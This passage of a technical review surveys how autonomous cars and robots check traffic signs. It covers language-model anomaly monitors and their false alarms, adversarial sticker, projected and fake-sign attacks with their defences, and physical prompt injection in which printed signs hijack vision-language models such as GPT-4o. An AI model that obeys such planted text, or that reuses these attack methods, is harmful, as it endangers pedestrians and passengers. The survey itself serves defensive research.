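Neither geometric rule can distinguish between two lanes of the same road. A sign for the exit lane may be within 5 metres of the main carriageway and inside a polygon that covers both the lane and the carriageway. The car then has to use arrow plates, lane markings or the sign's content, as the Paris prototype did.

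### Supplementary plates

A plate below a sign can restrict it to lorries, certain hours, wet roads or one direction. A vehicle can easily check some of these conditions because it has a clock and its manufacturer knows whether it is a lorry, though towing a trailer may change its legal category. A car that reads the 60 on a sign but misses the lorry symbol underneath will falsely accept the limit, however accurately it has located the sign.

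The plate is also harder to read than the sign. If its lettering is a third as tall as the digits on the sign, the camera can read it only from about a third of the distance. A car at 90 km/h that reads the number from 90 metres away would read the plate from 30 metres, about 1.2 seconds before passing it. A speed display can still update in time, since the EU test allows two seconds after the sign. A car that controls its own speed may have to start braking before it can determine whether the limit applies. The car can often detect a plate before it can read it, and the plate's presence is itself a reason to treat the limit as conditional.

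### Signs inside larger panels

Some signs are printed inside other signs, such as a speed limit disc on a large information board. Lazar and colleagues call these *embedded*. A detector that finds the disc and the board separately may report two signs and send the disc to the wrong part of the software.

Their software marks a sign as embedded in a larger one if it meets three conditions. Its outline in the image must lie entirely within the outline of the larger sign. The centres of the two signs must be close together in three-dimensional space, which excludes a small sign standing in front of a distant board. The two signs must also face almost the same way. Once a sign meets all three conditions in a single frame, the software keeps the label for as long as it tracks the sign, so a passing lorry cannot make the label switch on and off.

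Of the signs the classifier marked as embedded, 99% were embedded (0.99 precision), and it found 99% of all embedded signs (0.99 recall). These results are much better than those for relevance, probably because whether a sign is embedded is a purely geometric question. But the embedded label is also less informative, because a limit on an information board gets the same label whether it applies here or describes a road further ahead. The classifier might also miss the stop sign on the school bus billboard, because it compares a sign with a larger traffic sign, and a billboard isn't a traffic sign.

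### Rules that link appearance to meaning

Engineers can also write down what they know about signs as explicit rules. An *ontology* is a formal description of the things in some domain and the relations between them. Calvagna, Ghosh and Soudjani (2023), in *Using Knowledge Awareness to improve Safety of Autonomous Driving*, built one for a selection of European traffic signs. The relation "hasColor" links a stop sign to red, "hasShape" links it to an octagon, and "hasAction" links it to halting and giving way. Software can translate these relations into logical rules. For a give-way sign, the rules are:

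- sign and red and triangle → give-way sign
- give-way sign → next, give way
- sign → next, slow down

A planning tool then builds a controller that follows the rules whatever the car encounters. Because the last rule applies to every sign, the car starts to slow down before it knows which sign it is approaching. (The paper gives the give-way sign's colour as yellow in the ontology and red in the rule. If the software used the ontology to check readings, a slip like this could make it reject every genuine red give-way sign.)

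Calvagna and colleagues simulated 10,000 approaches to a stop sign whose features became visible at random points. In one set-up, a controller that needed to see the whole sign detected it too late to stop in 65% of runs, while the controller with the ontology never did. When the features appeared at more irregular intervals, the first controller failed in about 90% of runs and the one with the ontology in about 50%.

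The rules therefore reduced false rejections. The simulation contained only genuine signs, so it did not measure false acceptances, which the rules would probably increase. For example, a stop sign on a T-shirt is red and octagonal, and the car would slow down for it as soon as it recognised any kind of sign.

An ontology can check plausibility if the software uses its relations to look for contradictions. If the classifier reports a stop sign but the outline is a triangle, one of the two must be wrong. To reject the billboard, the ontology would also need facts about where signs belong, such as "a stop sign stands on a post near a junction". It would then need exceptions for school buses, road workers and signs hung over the road, and engineers would have to think of each one in advance.

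### Asking a language model whether a scene could mislead the car

Language models can apply general knowledge without a written rule for every case. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses one to detect *semantic anomalies*, the paper's term for combinations of familiar objects that can mislead a robot. For example, a stop sign on a billboard can cause a vehicle to make a dangerous stop.

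Their system passed the camera image twice a second to an object detector, which produced a text description such as "a stop sign near the road". The system inserted this description into a prompt for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. An example in the prompt showed the model how to consider, for each object, whether it was common, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then labelled the whole scene normal or anomalous.

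Elhafsi and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a simple planner that stopped for every stop sign it detected. They added billboards with stop signs and trucks carrying traffic lights. Without intervention, every anomaly made the car stop in an unsafe place, such as the middle of a junction. The table shows how often the monitor detected the anomalies and raised false alarms at ordinary signs and lights.

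| | Anomalies caught | False alarms at ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs (on billboards) | 94% | 9% |
| Traffic lights (on trucks) | 84% | 46% |

The first column gives the share of anomalies that triggered at least one alarm while in view, but the second gives false alarms per check. At two checks a second, a rate of 46% means almost one false alarm every second at ordinary traffic lights. Counting a single alarm as a catch also makes a high detection rate easier to reach. In the truck scenes, the monitor raised a false alarm on 20% of the checks when the truck was out of view. If a truck stayed in view for ten checks, random alarms at that rate would catch it 89% of the time.

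Elhafsi and colleagues got stronger evidence when they took perfect scene descriptions directly from the simulator. The monitor then caught every anomaly, and false alarms fell to 3% at ordinary stop signs and 15% at ordinary traffic lights. Many of the earlier errors therefore came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. The language model also made mistakes, once labelling a billboard scene normal on the grounds that the car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Changing the order of the objects in that description reversed the answer.

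Elhafsi and colleagues also tried a conventional method that measures how uncertain the object detector is. It caught only 13% of the billboards, because the detector was right to report a stop sign. But in a test of finding the detector's mistakes, the conventional method caught 80% and the language model 9%. Both raised many false alarms. A car would need both checks, because the conventional method tests whether the car read the sign correctly and the language model tests whether the sign means what it seems to.

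### Faster versions and their false alarms

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, addressed the delay. A fast check compares each scene with scenes that the robot has handled safely before, and calls a slower language model only if nothing similar is on record. Each description becomes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The anomaly score for a new embedding e is

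s(e) = − max over past embeddings eᵢ of (eᵢ · e) ÷ (|eᵢ| |e|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. The software raises an alarm when s is above a threshold. The main tests used a threshold that 95% of past normal scenes fell below, so about 5% of normal scenes will set off an alarm.

The fast check ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason about a scene, and a car at 90 km/h covers more than 450 metres in that time. So after an alarm, the planner chooses movements that keep several safe options open until the language model answers. In a text-only test with an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a safe fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

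*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a similar check for ships. In a small test, the check caught every anomaly with about 4% false alarms, but the hazards had been edited into the images.

A stricter test on driving scenes gave much lower figures. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) used the simulated billboards and trucks again and scored every frame separately. They compared GPT-4o with a method that divides the image into objects and looks for each object's closest match in a database of normal scenes.

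| | Billboard stop signs caught | False alarms | Traffic lights on trucks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 3% | 30% | 6% |
| Object embeddings | 17% | 11% | 54% | 17% |

Part of the drop from 2023's 94% and 84% comes from stricter scoring, under which one alarm per encounter is no longer enough. Ronecker and colleagues also found that embeddings respond mainly to unfamiliar objects. A simpler version of their method sometimes flagged the Tesla Cybertruck, which was missing from the database, instead of the traffic lights on it. A billboard with a stop sign is difficult for this approach because both are common in normal scenes.

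Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, got a vision-language model to check a scene in about half a second. On video from a British hazard perception test, it caught 51 of 66 hazards but raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal scenes. Only 38% of its alarms were correct, below the researchers' target of at least 80%. The model met that target on still images of road damage, but 79% of those images showed damage, so most alarms were likely to be right. A more compressed version of the model had the best overall accuracy on the video, at 69%, but it missed 59 of the 66 hazards.

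Neither dataset included misread traffic signals, so the figures are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle billboards or T-shirts. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the monitor must not be the only safety layer. They suggest requiring several alarms in a row before the car reacts, though this would slow its response.

### Checking the action as well as the scene

An alarm about an unusual scene is unhelpful if the car handles the scene correctly, for example by driving past a stop sign pictured on a billboard at normal speed. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore had a vision-language model decide what the car should do and then compared this with what the car did.

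The model receives a short stretch of video that ends 2.5 seconds before the clip does, so it cannot copy the car's final action. It chooses between continuing, slowing, stopping and waiting. In one example, it identified the stop sign as painted on a billboard and concluded that the car should continue. A text summary of the car's movement then showed that the car had stopped, so the monitor reported an anomaly.

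Adejumo and colleagues tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips, including stop signs on clothing and traffic lights carried as cargo. It classified 83.0% of them correctly, compared with 74.5% when the same model processed the whole video and produced a single answer. Missed errors fell from 51 to 25, but false alarms rose from 9 to 15. These results may overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers chose part of the prompt after trying more than 30 wordings on the same clips.

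In a variant with hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of the 70 cases where the car reacted to something harmless, such as a picture of a stop sign. It caught only 19 of the 40 where the car ignored a real hazard in an unusual form, such as a fire hose across the road. So it was much better at detecting errors like false acceptance than ones like false rejection. The comparison rule treats continuing and slowing as equivalent, so a car that slowed sharply for the billboard without stopping would pass the check.

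The variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip, by which time a car travelling at 90 km/h would be more than a kilometre past the billboard. The method could still help with reviewing recorded drives, for example to find billboards for the shared list of false detections in *Handling Unmapped Speed Limit Signs*.

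## Detecting altered, fake and projected signs

The billboards and trucks in the previous examples misled cars by accident. An attacker can choose the sign, its location and the false value it shows. Researchers demonstrated this between 2017 and 2020, first with altered signs and then with projected ones. Prior knowledge could have exposed the deception each time, but the software made little use of it.

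### Three demonstrations

A neural network can misclassify an object after changes that a person would ignore. Researchers call an input changed in this way an *adversarial example*. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) made one by putting black and white stickers that resembled graffiti on a real stop sign. A network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

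The sign's shape would have exposed the error, because an American stop sign is a red octagon, a speed limit sign is a white rectangle, and the stickers did not change the outline. A map showing a stop sign at that junction would also have helped. The network used neither, because it only classified a cropped picture of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues built the network themselves, so the experiment revealed a weakness in a common kind of classifier but did not show how any car on sale would behave.

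In February 2020 the security company McAfee reported a test on two Tesla models from 2016, whose cameras came from the supplier Mobileye. The camera read a slightly altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The cruise control began to accelerate towards that speed, and the driver braked long before the car reached it. This worked only with the first version of the cruise control feature, and only when the driver switched it on in a particular way. McAfee did not consider it a serious risk to motorists, according to Fortune (2020), and a newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly in limited tests.

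A reading of 85 on a 35 mph road contradicts several priors, including the mapped limit and the type of road, since 85 mph is the highest limit in the United States and applies on hardly any roads. If the car checked either of these, the check did not stop the cruise control from accelerating. Mobileye replied that a person could also have misread the sign (TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*). That may be true of the digits alone, but a driver who read 85 on an ordinary street would doubt it. Mobileye also said, as quoted in *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*, that autonomous vehicles would also use crowdsourced maps to confirm what the camera reads, which amounts to accepting that the camera needs a prior.

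The third demonstration used no physical signs. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) studied "phantoms", flat images that a projector or screen shows for a fraction of a second. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance system.) A stop sign inserted into an advertisement on a digital billboard made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road made it brake.

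Real signs do not vanish after half a second, and real pedestrians have depth. The Tesla's radar could have checked for a solid object, but the car braked anyway. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers attributed this to a "better safe than sorry" policy. That policy makes sense for pedestrians, because a car that ignored every pedestrian its radar missed would sometimes hit one, but it makes less sense for a stop sign where there is no junction.

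The same group had already tested which features of a sign the Mobileye 630 PRO checks. This commercial device warns the driver but does not control the car. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues found that it rejected projected signs with the wrong shape but accepted ones with the wrong colours. *MobilBye* (2019) reports that it also accepted a wide range of diameters. So the device apparently used its knowledge of shapes but not of colours, and did not test size strictly. In one demonstration, it reported a 90 km/h limit on a street where the limit was 30. The news article *Signs from above* says Mobileye insisted that this was not a flaw, because the device had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it.

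### Do published attacks work on recent cars?

The attacks in most research papers target networks that the researchers can inspect. An attack on a production car usually has to *transfer*, meaning that the attacker develops it on one network and hopes it also works on another. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how often attacks transfer.

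The researchers tested four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not disclose which car they left out or which result belongs to which car. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that are meant to hide a sign from the camera, and developed each attack on two networks. They tested each of the 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign in three drives.

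Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks targeted stop signs and fooled the same car in all three runs. That car still recognised the altered speed limit signs. The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sunshine, so they give little evidence about how the attacks would perform in rain, in darkness or at normal speeds.

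Wang and colleagues then showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. The software appears to store the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. This is a sensible design because a lorry can block the camera's view of a real sign at the last moment.

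The memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and store the sign, and the attack works in stretch i with probability fᵢ. Then:

P(hiding succeeds) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(faking succeeds) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

Because the car remembers a sign after one correct detection, an attacker has to succeed in every stretch to hide a real sign, but in only one to fake a sign. With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking works 97% of the time.

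The team applied the formulas to attacks on research networks. One attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated chance of keeping the sign hidden for the whole approach was 6.6%. Another published method had one version for hiding signs and one for faking them. When the attacker knew the network, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. On unfamiliar networks, they were 12.4% and 64.2%.

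Both formulas treat the stretches as independent. If one cause, such as the colour of the light, makes an attack work or fail along the whole approach, hiding a sign is easier than the formula suggests and faking one is harder. Memory also can't explain all the failures in the car tests. The one car without memory resisted every attack on its stop sign recognition, and the car that two attacks defeated had memory. Wang and colleagues present memory as only one possible major factor.

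The result means that a plausibility check has to run before the software stores a sign, or be able to delete the sign afterwards. A filter that rejects a fake sign in nine frames out of ten is of little use if the software stores the sign from the tenth. For signs with altered numbers, the outcome also depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one. If it does, the vehicle uses the limit it read closest to the sign, where the camera usually has its best view.

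### Agreement with surrounding objects

Some defences check whether an object fits the rest of the scene. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a separate *auto-encoder* for each type of object. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, which it does well only for inputs like those it was trained on. When the object detector labels an object, for example as a "speed limit sign", the software passes a description of the object and its context to the auto-encoder for that type. If the reconstruction differs a lot from the input, the software treats the object as out of place and reports a possible attack.

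On two collections of everyday photographs, the method's ROC-AUC was above 0.95 in most cases. ROC-AUC is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen attacked object a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. It does not give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. A detector with a similar ROC-AUC might, for example, catch 90% of attacks and raise false alarms on 5% of normal objects. As with map changes, attacks are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber them.

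The method should work best when the attack makes the software mistake one type of object for a very different one. A stop sign misread as a 45 mph limit could plausibly be caught, because a stop sign fits the junction behind it better. A 35 mph limit misread as 85 is harder to catch, since both are speed limit signs and the software would need to have learned which limits suit which streets.

The more recent *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs two networks on the same scene and compares their outputs. An object detector draws a box around each object, and a segmentation network marks the object's outline. An attack designed for one network may not affect the other, so the method treats disagreement between them as a sign of a possible attack. It needs no examples of attacks for training, so it does not depend on knowing future attacks in advance.

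But two networks may share the same weakness. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes flat images on the road surface that look like vehicles from the camera's position and that deceived detectors of several different designs. The paper attributes this to similarities in how the detectors extract image features. Where networks share these similarities, a second network adds less independent evidence than a radar or a map would. Comparing networks also does not protect against a well-made fake sign, because it does look like a sign and both networks would classify it as one.

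An attacker who knows about a context check can design the attack to evade it. *ADC* (2021) presents attacks of this kind on object detection. The attacker has to find a change that produces a wrong label that fits the scene. This gives some protection by limiting the attacker's options, but a false speed limit will fit the scene on most streets.

### Consistency of motion and size

A real sign gets larger in the camera image in a predictable way as the car approaches. If a sign of width W is at distance d, its width in the image is

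w = f × W ÷ d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and a sign is 15 pixels wide. After the car has driven 25 metres, it is 30 pixels wide. The width has doubled, so the distance has halved, and the sign must now be 25 metres away. Its real width is then 30 × 25 ÷ 1,000, or 0.75 metres, which is reasonable for a road sign. If the calculation gave three metres, the "sign" would more likely be an image on the side of a building. The car needs only one camera and its own speed for this test. The Mobileye 630 PRO, which accepted such different diameters, can't have applied it strictly.

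PercepGuard, described in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), learns these patterns from data. It records the box around an object over a series of frames, and a second network predicts the object's type from the movement and size of the box alone. If the box moves like a car but the camera software reports a pedestrian, PercepGuard raises an alarm. In an outside test with 147 series in which an attack made cars look like pedestrians, it achieved an F1 score of 0.781. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

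This check is much weaker for traffic signs. A stop sign and a speed limit sign of similar size both stand still, so the movement of the bounding box barely helps to tell them apart and doesn't help to identify the number. Motion can reveal that an 80 is on the back of a lorry, but not that a 35 is being read as 85.

Attackers can also keep an object's apparent movement within the normal range. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifted the boxes around vehicles, without making any object appear, vanish or change type. PercepGuard detected the attack in 4 of the 400 attacked scenes. The attack targeted predictions of other vehicles' paths, not signs, but it shows how much the detection rate depends on the attacker's goal.

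Sudden changes in detected objects are another clue to an attack. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that a short-lived projection leaves no physical trace for investigators but may cause such changes. In a case study in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), the camera software reported a stop sign in three frames and then a speed limit sign in the same place. Conventional software would have dropped the stop sign, but HUDSON, a driving agent based on a language model, detected the inconsistency and slowed down in case it had to stop.

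That worked because the first three readings were correct. If somebody altered the sign before the car arrived, the camera may misread it in every frame, leaving no change to detect. The check can also raise false alarms, since a genuine sign appears just as suddenly when a van moves out of the way.

*AD$^2$* (2026) adds a comparison between cameras. It trains a classifier on images from cameras with overlapping views and from successive moments, so that the classifier learns how much these images normally agree. This should help most against interference that affects one camera or one moment. It would not detect a fake sign on a post, because all the cameras would record the same sign.

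### Depth and surface checks for projections

*Phantom of the ADAS* also proposed GhostBusters, a defence that uses only the camera. A 2023 patent application for the same approach, *METHODS FOR DETECTING PHANTOM PROJECTION ATTACKS AGAINST COMPUTER VISION ALGORITHMS*, describes the steps. After the car's ordinary software detects a sign, GhostBusters prepares four versions of the image, each for a separate small network.

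The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign blanked out, so it can assess only whether a sign would make sense in that position, for example on a post rather than in the middle of a tree. The surface network receives a close crop of the sign in colour and checks for patterns such as bricks or leaves showing through. The light network receives the same crop reduced to brightness, because light reflected by a painted sign looks different from a projection. The depth network receives a record of how each point in the crop moved since the previous frame. When a car moves, a sign on a post shifts against the background, whereas a projection on a wall moves with the wall.

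A fifth network combines the four networks' internal representations rather than their yes-or-no outputs, so it can learn, for instance, that an odd surface matters more when the lighting is odd too. If it classifies the sign as a phantom, it sends that result to the car's decision-making software. The application also lists clues that the four networks do not test directly, such as the wrong size, a skewed angle or blurred edges.

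*Phantom of the ADAS* reports that GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. If a detector raises no false alarms on n genuine signs, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. With 3,000 test signs, for example, that is one in a thousand, and a car could pass a thousand signs in a few weeks. The light network might also reject real electronic signs showing variable speed limits on motorways if its training images contained few of them, because they emit light as phantoms do.

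The researchers tested GhostBusters against attacks on the networks themselves, and using four different aspects of the image should make such attacks harder. But the method addresses only projected and displayed images. A printed fake on a post has a normal surface, normal reflections and real depth, and an altered sign stands where a sign should be. *PHANTOM*, which uses flat images on the road, argues that training a detector on examples of the attack can't cover all the possible shapes and viewing angles. Lidar or radar would be a more direct check, since either could show that no vehicle is standing on the road.

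### Logical rules joined to a classifier

The shape of the stop sign would have exposed the stickers in the first demonstration. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system that uses such facts. It keeps the ordinary sign classifier and adds simple detectors for shape, colour and content. Two kinds of rule connect them to the answer:

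- A permissive rule gives sufficient evidence: if the sign says "STOP", it is a stop sign.
- A preventative rule gives a necessary condition: if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon.

The detectors make mistakes, so the rules are not absolute. The system uses examples to learn a weight for each rule and for the classifier. For each possible answer, it adds up the weights of everything consistent with that answer. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its total.

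Suppose the classifier has a weight of 2 and each rule has a weight of 3. The camera sees a stop sign with stickers on it, and the classifier wrongly reports that it is not a stop sign. The other detectors find the word "STOP" and an octagon. The answer "stop sign" satisfies both rules but contradicts the classifier, so it scores 3 + 3 = 6. The answer "not a stop sign" matches the classifier and satisfies the octagon rule, since other things can be octagons, but it breaks the rule about the word, so it scores 2 + 3 = 5. The probability of a stop sign is e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e⁵), or 73%, so the software overrules the classifier.

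Now suppose the classifier mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign. The sign is not octagonal, so "stop sign" breaks the preventative rule and totals 5, while "not a stop sign" totals 6. The probability of a stop sign falls to 27%. The first rule prevented a false rejection, and the preventative rule has now prevented a false acceptance.

On stop signs with stickers like those of Eykholt and colleagues, the classifier alone was right 5% of the time. Adding the rules raised its accuracy to 87.5% and left its accuracy on unaltered signs at 100%. The published accuracies for both kinds of sign are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that each kind was tested on only about 40 images. Training the classifier on altered images, the usual defence, raised its accuracy on the stickered signs to between 12.5% and 50%, but stronger versions of this training made it worse at reading ordinary signs.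 A second kind of training, designed for physical attacks, reached 90% on its own and 100% with the rules.

The rules helped less against another type of attack, which makes small changes to every pixel. Against the strongest version of this attack, they raised accuracy from 3.6% to 26.1%. In that set-up, they also lowered accuracy on unaltered signs from 99.4% to 98.3%.

Gürel and colleagues also proved that adding detectors can make the result as accurate as one likes. In a simplified case with n equally good detectors for each kind of rule,

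accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is how often a detector supplies its evidence when it should, and ε is how often it does so when it should not. With α at 0.8 and ε at 0.2, the guarantee is only 51% for one detector of each kind, but 97% for five.

The proof assumes that the detectors make independent errors. That is reasonable when the attacker knows only about the classifier, as in the main experiments, where the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier but did not target the shape, colour and content detectors. The team also tried attacks developed on a copy of the whole system, which is a harder test but still does not give the attacker full knowledge. An attacker who knew every rule would look for one alteration that affects several detectors at once, and the detectors' errors would no longer be independent.

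Such rules are also better at distinguishing types of sign than the values on them, because speed limit signs for 35 and 85 have the same shape, colours and layout. A separate digit detector could check the value, but it would read the same altered digit.

### Fakes that people would believe too

Each check rules out some attacks, and those that remain look increasingly like real signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used an image generator to create pictures that sign recognition software accepts as traffic signs. But when the pictures were shown to 121 people, only 21% perceived them as normal signs, compared with 68% for an older type of attack image that included the word "STOP".

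A rule that every stop sign must carry the word "stop" would therefore reject many of the fakes that only a machine would mistake for real signs. An attacker who knew the rule could add the word, but drivers and police officers would then be more likely to notice a stop sign where none belongs and report it. This seems to be the most that checks on appearance can achieve. They can't reject a fake that is physically identical to a real sign. To reject one, the car needs another source of information, most obviously the map.

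### What a map check cannot catch

A map would have contradicted the 85 in McAfee's test, but the same project also produced a less obvious error. In the laboratory, McAfee altered a 35 mph sign so that a classifier read it as 45. If the map lists 35, a reading of 45 contradicts it, but the car would get the same reading if the authority had raised the limit. A limit of 45 is legal and suits the same kinds of street as 35. As the earlier calculation with tampering showed, more frames of the sign do not help the car tell the two cases apart. A car that lets signs only lower the mapped limit would reject a false 45 but accept a false 25.

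A sign where the map has none is harder still. Wang and colleagues put their test signs on the roof of a car park, where no map could have listed them, and all four cars recognised the unaltered ones. For 12 of the 13 American-market brands that offer sign recognition, the team found no evidence in manuals or on websites that the car combines the camera with other sources, though manuals may leave this out. But a car that rejected every unmapped sign would ignore most roadworks signs and fail the EU's approval test.

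The car could check the sign against other evidence, such as cones and workers nearby, a published record of roadworks, or a radio message from the road authority, but none of these is available everywhere. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) argued that communication between vehicles and their surroundings might reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks but would not eliminate them. One reason is that a missing message is only weak evidence that a sign is fake until nearly every real sign sends one.

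A check that starts with a detected sign never runs if somebody removes the sign or an attack hides it from the camera. A car with an HD map can detect that a listed sign is missing, but not whether someone stole it or the council removed it. If the missing sign is a stop sign, the car can reasonably stop anyway, since an unnecessary stop at a junction usually delays it by a few seconds. A navigation map that stores only speed limits doesn't list the signs themselves, so the car can't use it to detect that one is missing. A temporary sign at roadworks may never have been on either kind of map.

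## Robots that read written commands

Sign recognition software chooses its answer from a fixed list, such as the 29 German signs in the prototype by Bahlmann and colleagues. At worst, an attacker could make it report the wrong sign from the list. A vision-language model has no such list and can act on any text its camera can resolve, such as a poster, a parcel label or a handwritten note.

### Nothing in the image shows who wrote the text

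Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model as a function

y = f(p, I)

where p is the text prompt, which includes the robot's task, I is the camera image, and y is the answer, such as "stop" or a list of steps. The model converts the prompt and the image into a shared numerical representation, and a language model produces the answer from both. Nothing attached to a word on a wall identifies its author or shows whether that person may give the robot orders.

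Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the resulting problem "trust boundary confusion". In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates authorised users' commands from outside data. A robot can't treat everything its camera records as untrusted data, because some signs should override its owner's request. Chang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to turn right, which may guide a car around a roadblock, point drivers to a car park, or lure the car off a cliff. The words are the same in all three cases, so the robot has to judge them by their surroundings.

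Text can also mislead a robot without giving it a command. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) placed false labels around a simulated household robot that fetches objects. They report that the robot's original object detector was not susceptible to such labels because it did not compare images and text in a shared representation, so they added CLIP, a widely used model that does. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and a picture of a written word can match that word better than a picture of the object does.

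The false labels succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object. The full test set had 1,199 episodes, but the robot failed most of them even without an attack, so Iranmanesh and Liu counted only those where a failure could be clearly attributed to the label. The robot also saved the wrong name in its 3D map of the room and kept acting on the error after the label had left the camera's view, like the cars that stored a sign after detecting it once.

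### CHAI's four tests

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is an attack on AI that controls a physical machine. It uses a legible sign whose wording and appearance the attacker has tuned in advance against the robot's model. The attacker knows the robot's task and its standing prompt but can't touch the robot or its software.

Burbano and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In the first, a drone in an emergency must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded roof. In the second, a car has stopped for pedestrians, and the attacker wants it to move. In the third, a drone is searching for a police car, and the attacker puts text on an ordinary car. In the fourth, which used a real robotic car, another vehicle blocks the car's way.

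The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the answer the attacker wanted in the first three tasks. SceneTAP is an earlier attack that designs a separate text for each image. The last column shows the results when Burbano and colleagues reused their signs in images they had not worked with when designing them.

| Task | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 6% | 73% | 71% |
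| Driving | 6% | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 77% | 92% | 91% |

The second model, InternVL2.5 8B, is smaller, and anyone can download it. On new images, the signs succeeded 51% to 67% of the time. But the model gave the answer the attacker wanted in 15% to 33% of cases with no sign, so the signs added about 18 percentage points in driving, 30 in landing and 52 in tracking. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better text recognition.

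For the robotic car, researchers printed the signs and took photographs with the car's camera in different positions and lighting. GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the vehicle ahead, and 93% with a sign beside the route. InternVL's rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with one on the vehicle and 42% with one beside the route. In a flight simulation, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the hazardous roof diverted it in 92% of runs.

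GPT-4o's explanations show that it had enough information to reject the sign. In one example, it identified the vehicle ahead and the collision that moving forward could cause, but it gave the sign's text more weight than the obstacle and took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

The signs' wording mattered more than their appearance, but appearance could still decide whether an attack worked. In the landing task, tuning the appearance raised the rate at which signs misled GPT-4o from 25.5% to 72.75%. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the researchers do not fully understand why. Testing a robot with a few plain signs therefore reveals little about its safety, even if it ignores them all. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may be unable to read the text directing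 the robot.

### What raised and lowered success in later studies

An attack that uses written text works only if the robot can read it, so its success depends heavily on distance and viewing angle. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested such attacks on ten models in simulation and six on a small ground vehicle. The attacker did not know what the user had asked the robot to do. On the vehicle's navigation task, the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, success fell from 93% at one metre to 70% at four metres and 36% at five. It fell to 12% when the camera viewed the text at an angle of 60 degrees and to 30% when rough ground blurred the image, but darkness made little difference.

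Distance protects a robot driving towards the text only temporarily, since the letters look larger as it approaches. The attack success rates may be somewhat too high, because Ling and colleagues counted any answer that contained the attacker's target word as a success, even if it quoted the word to reject it.

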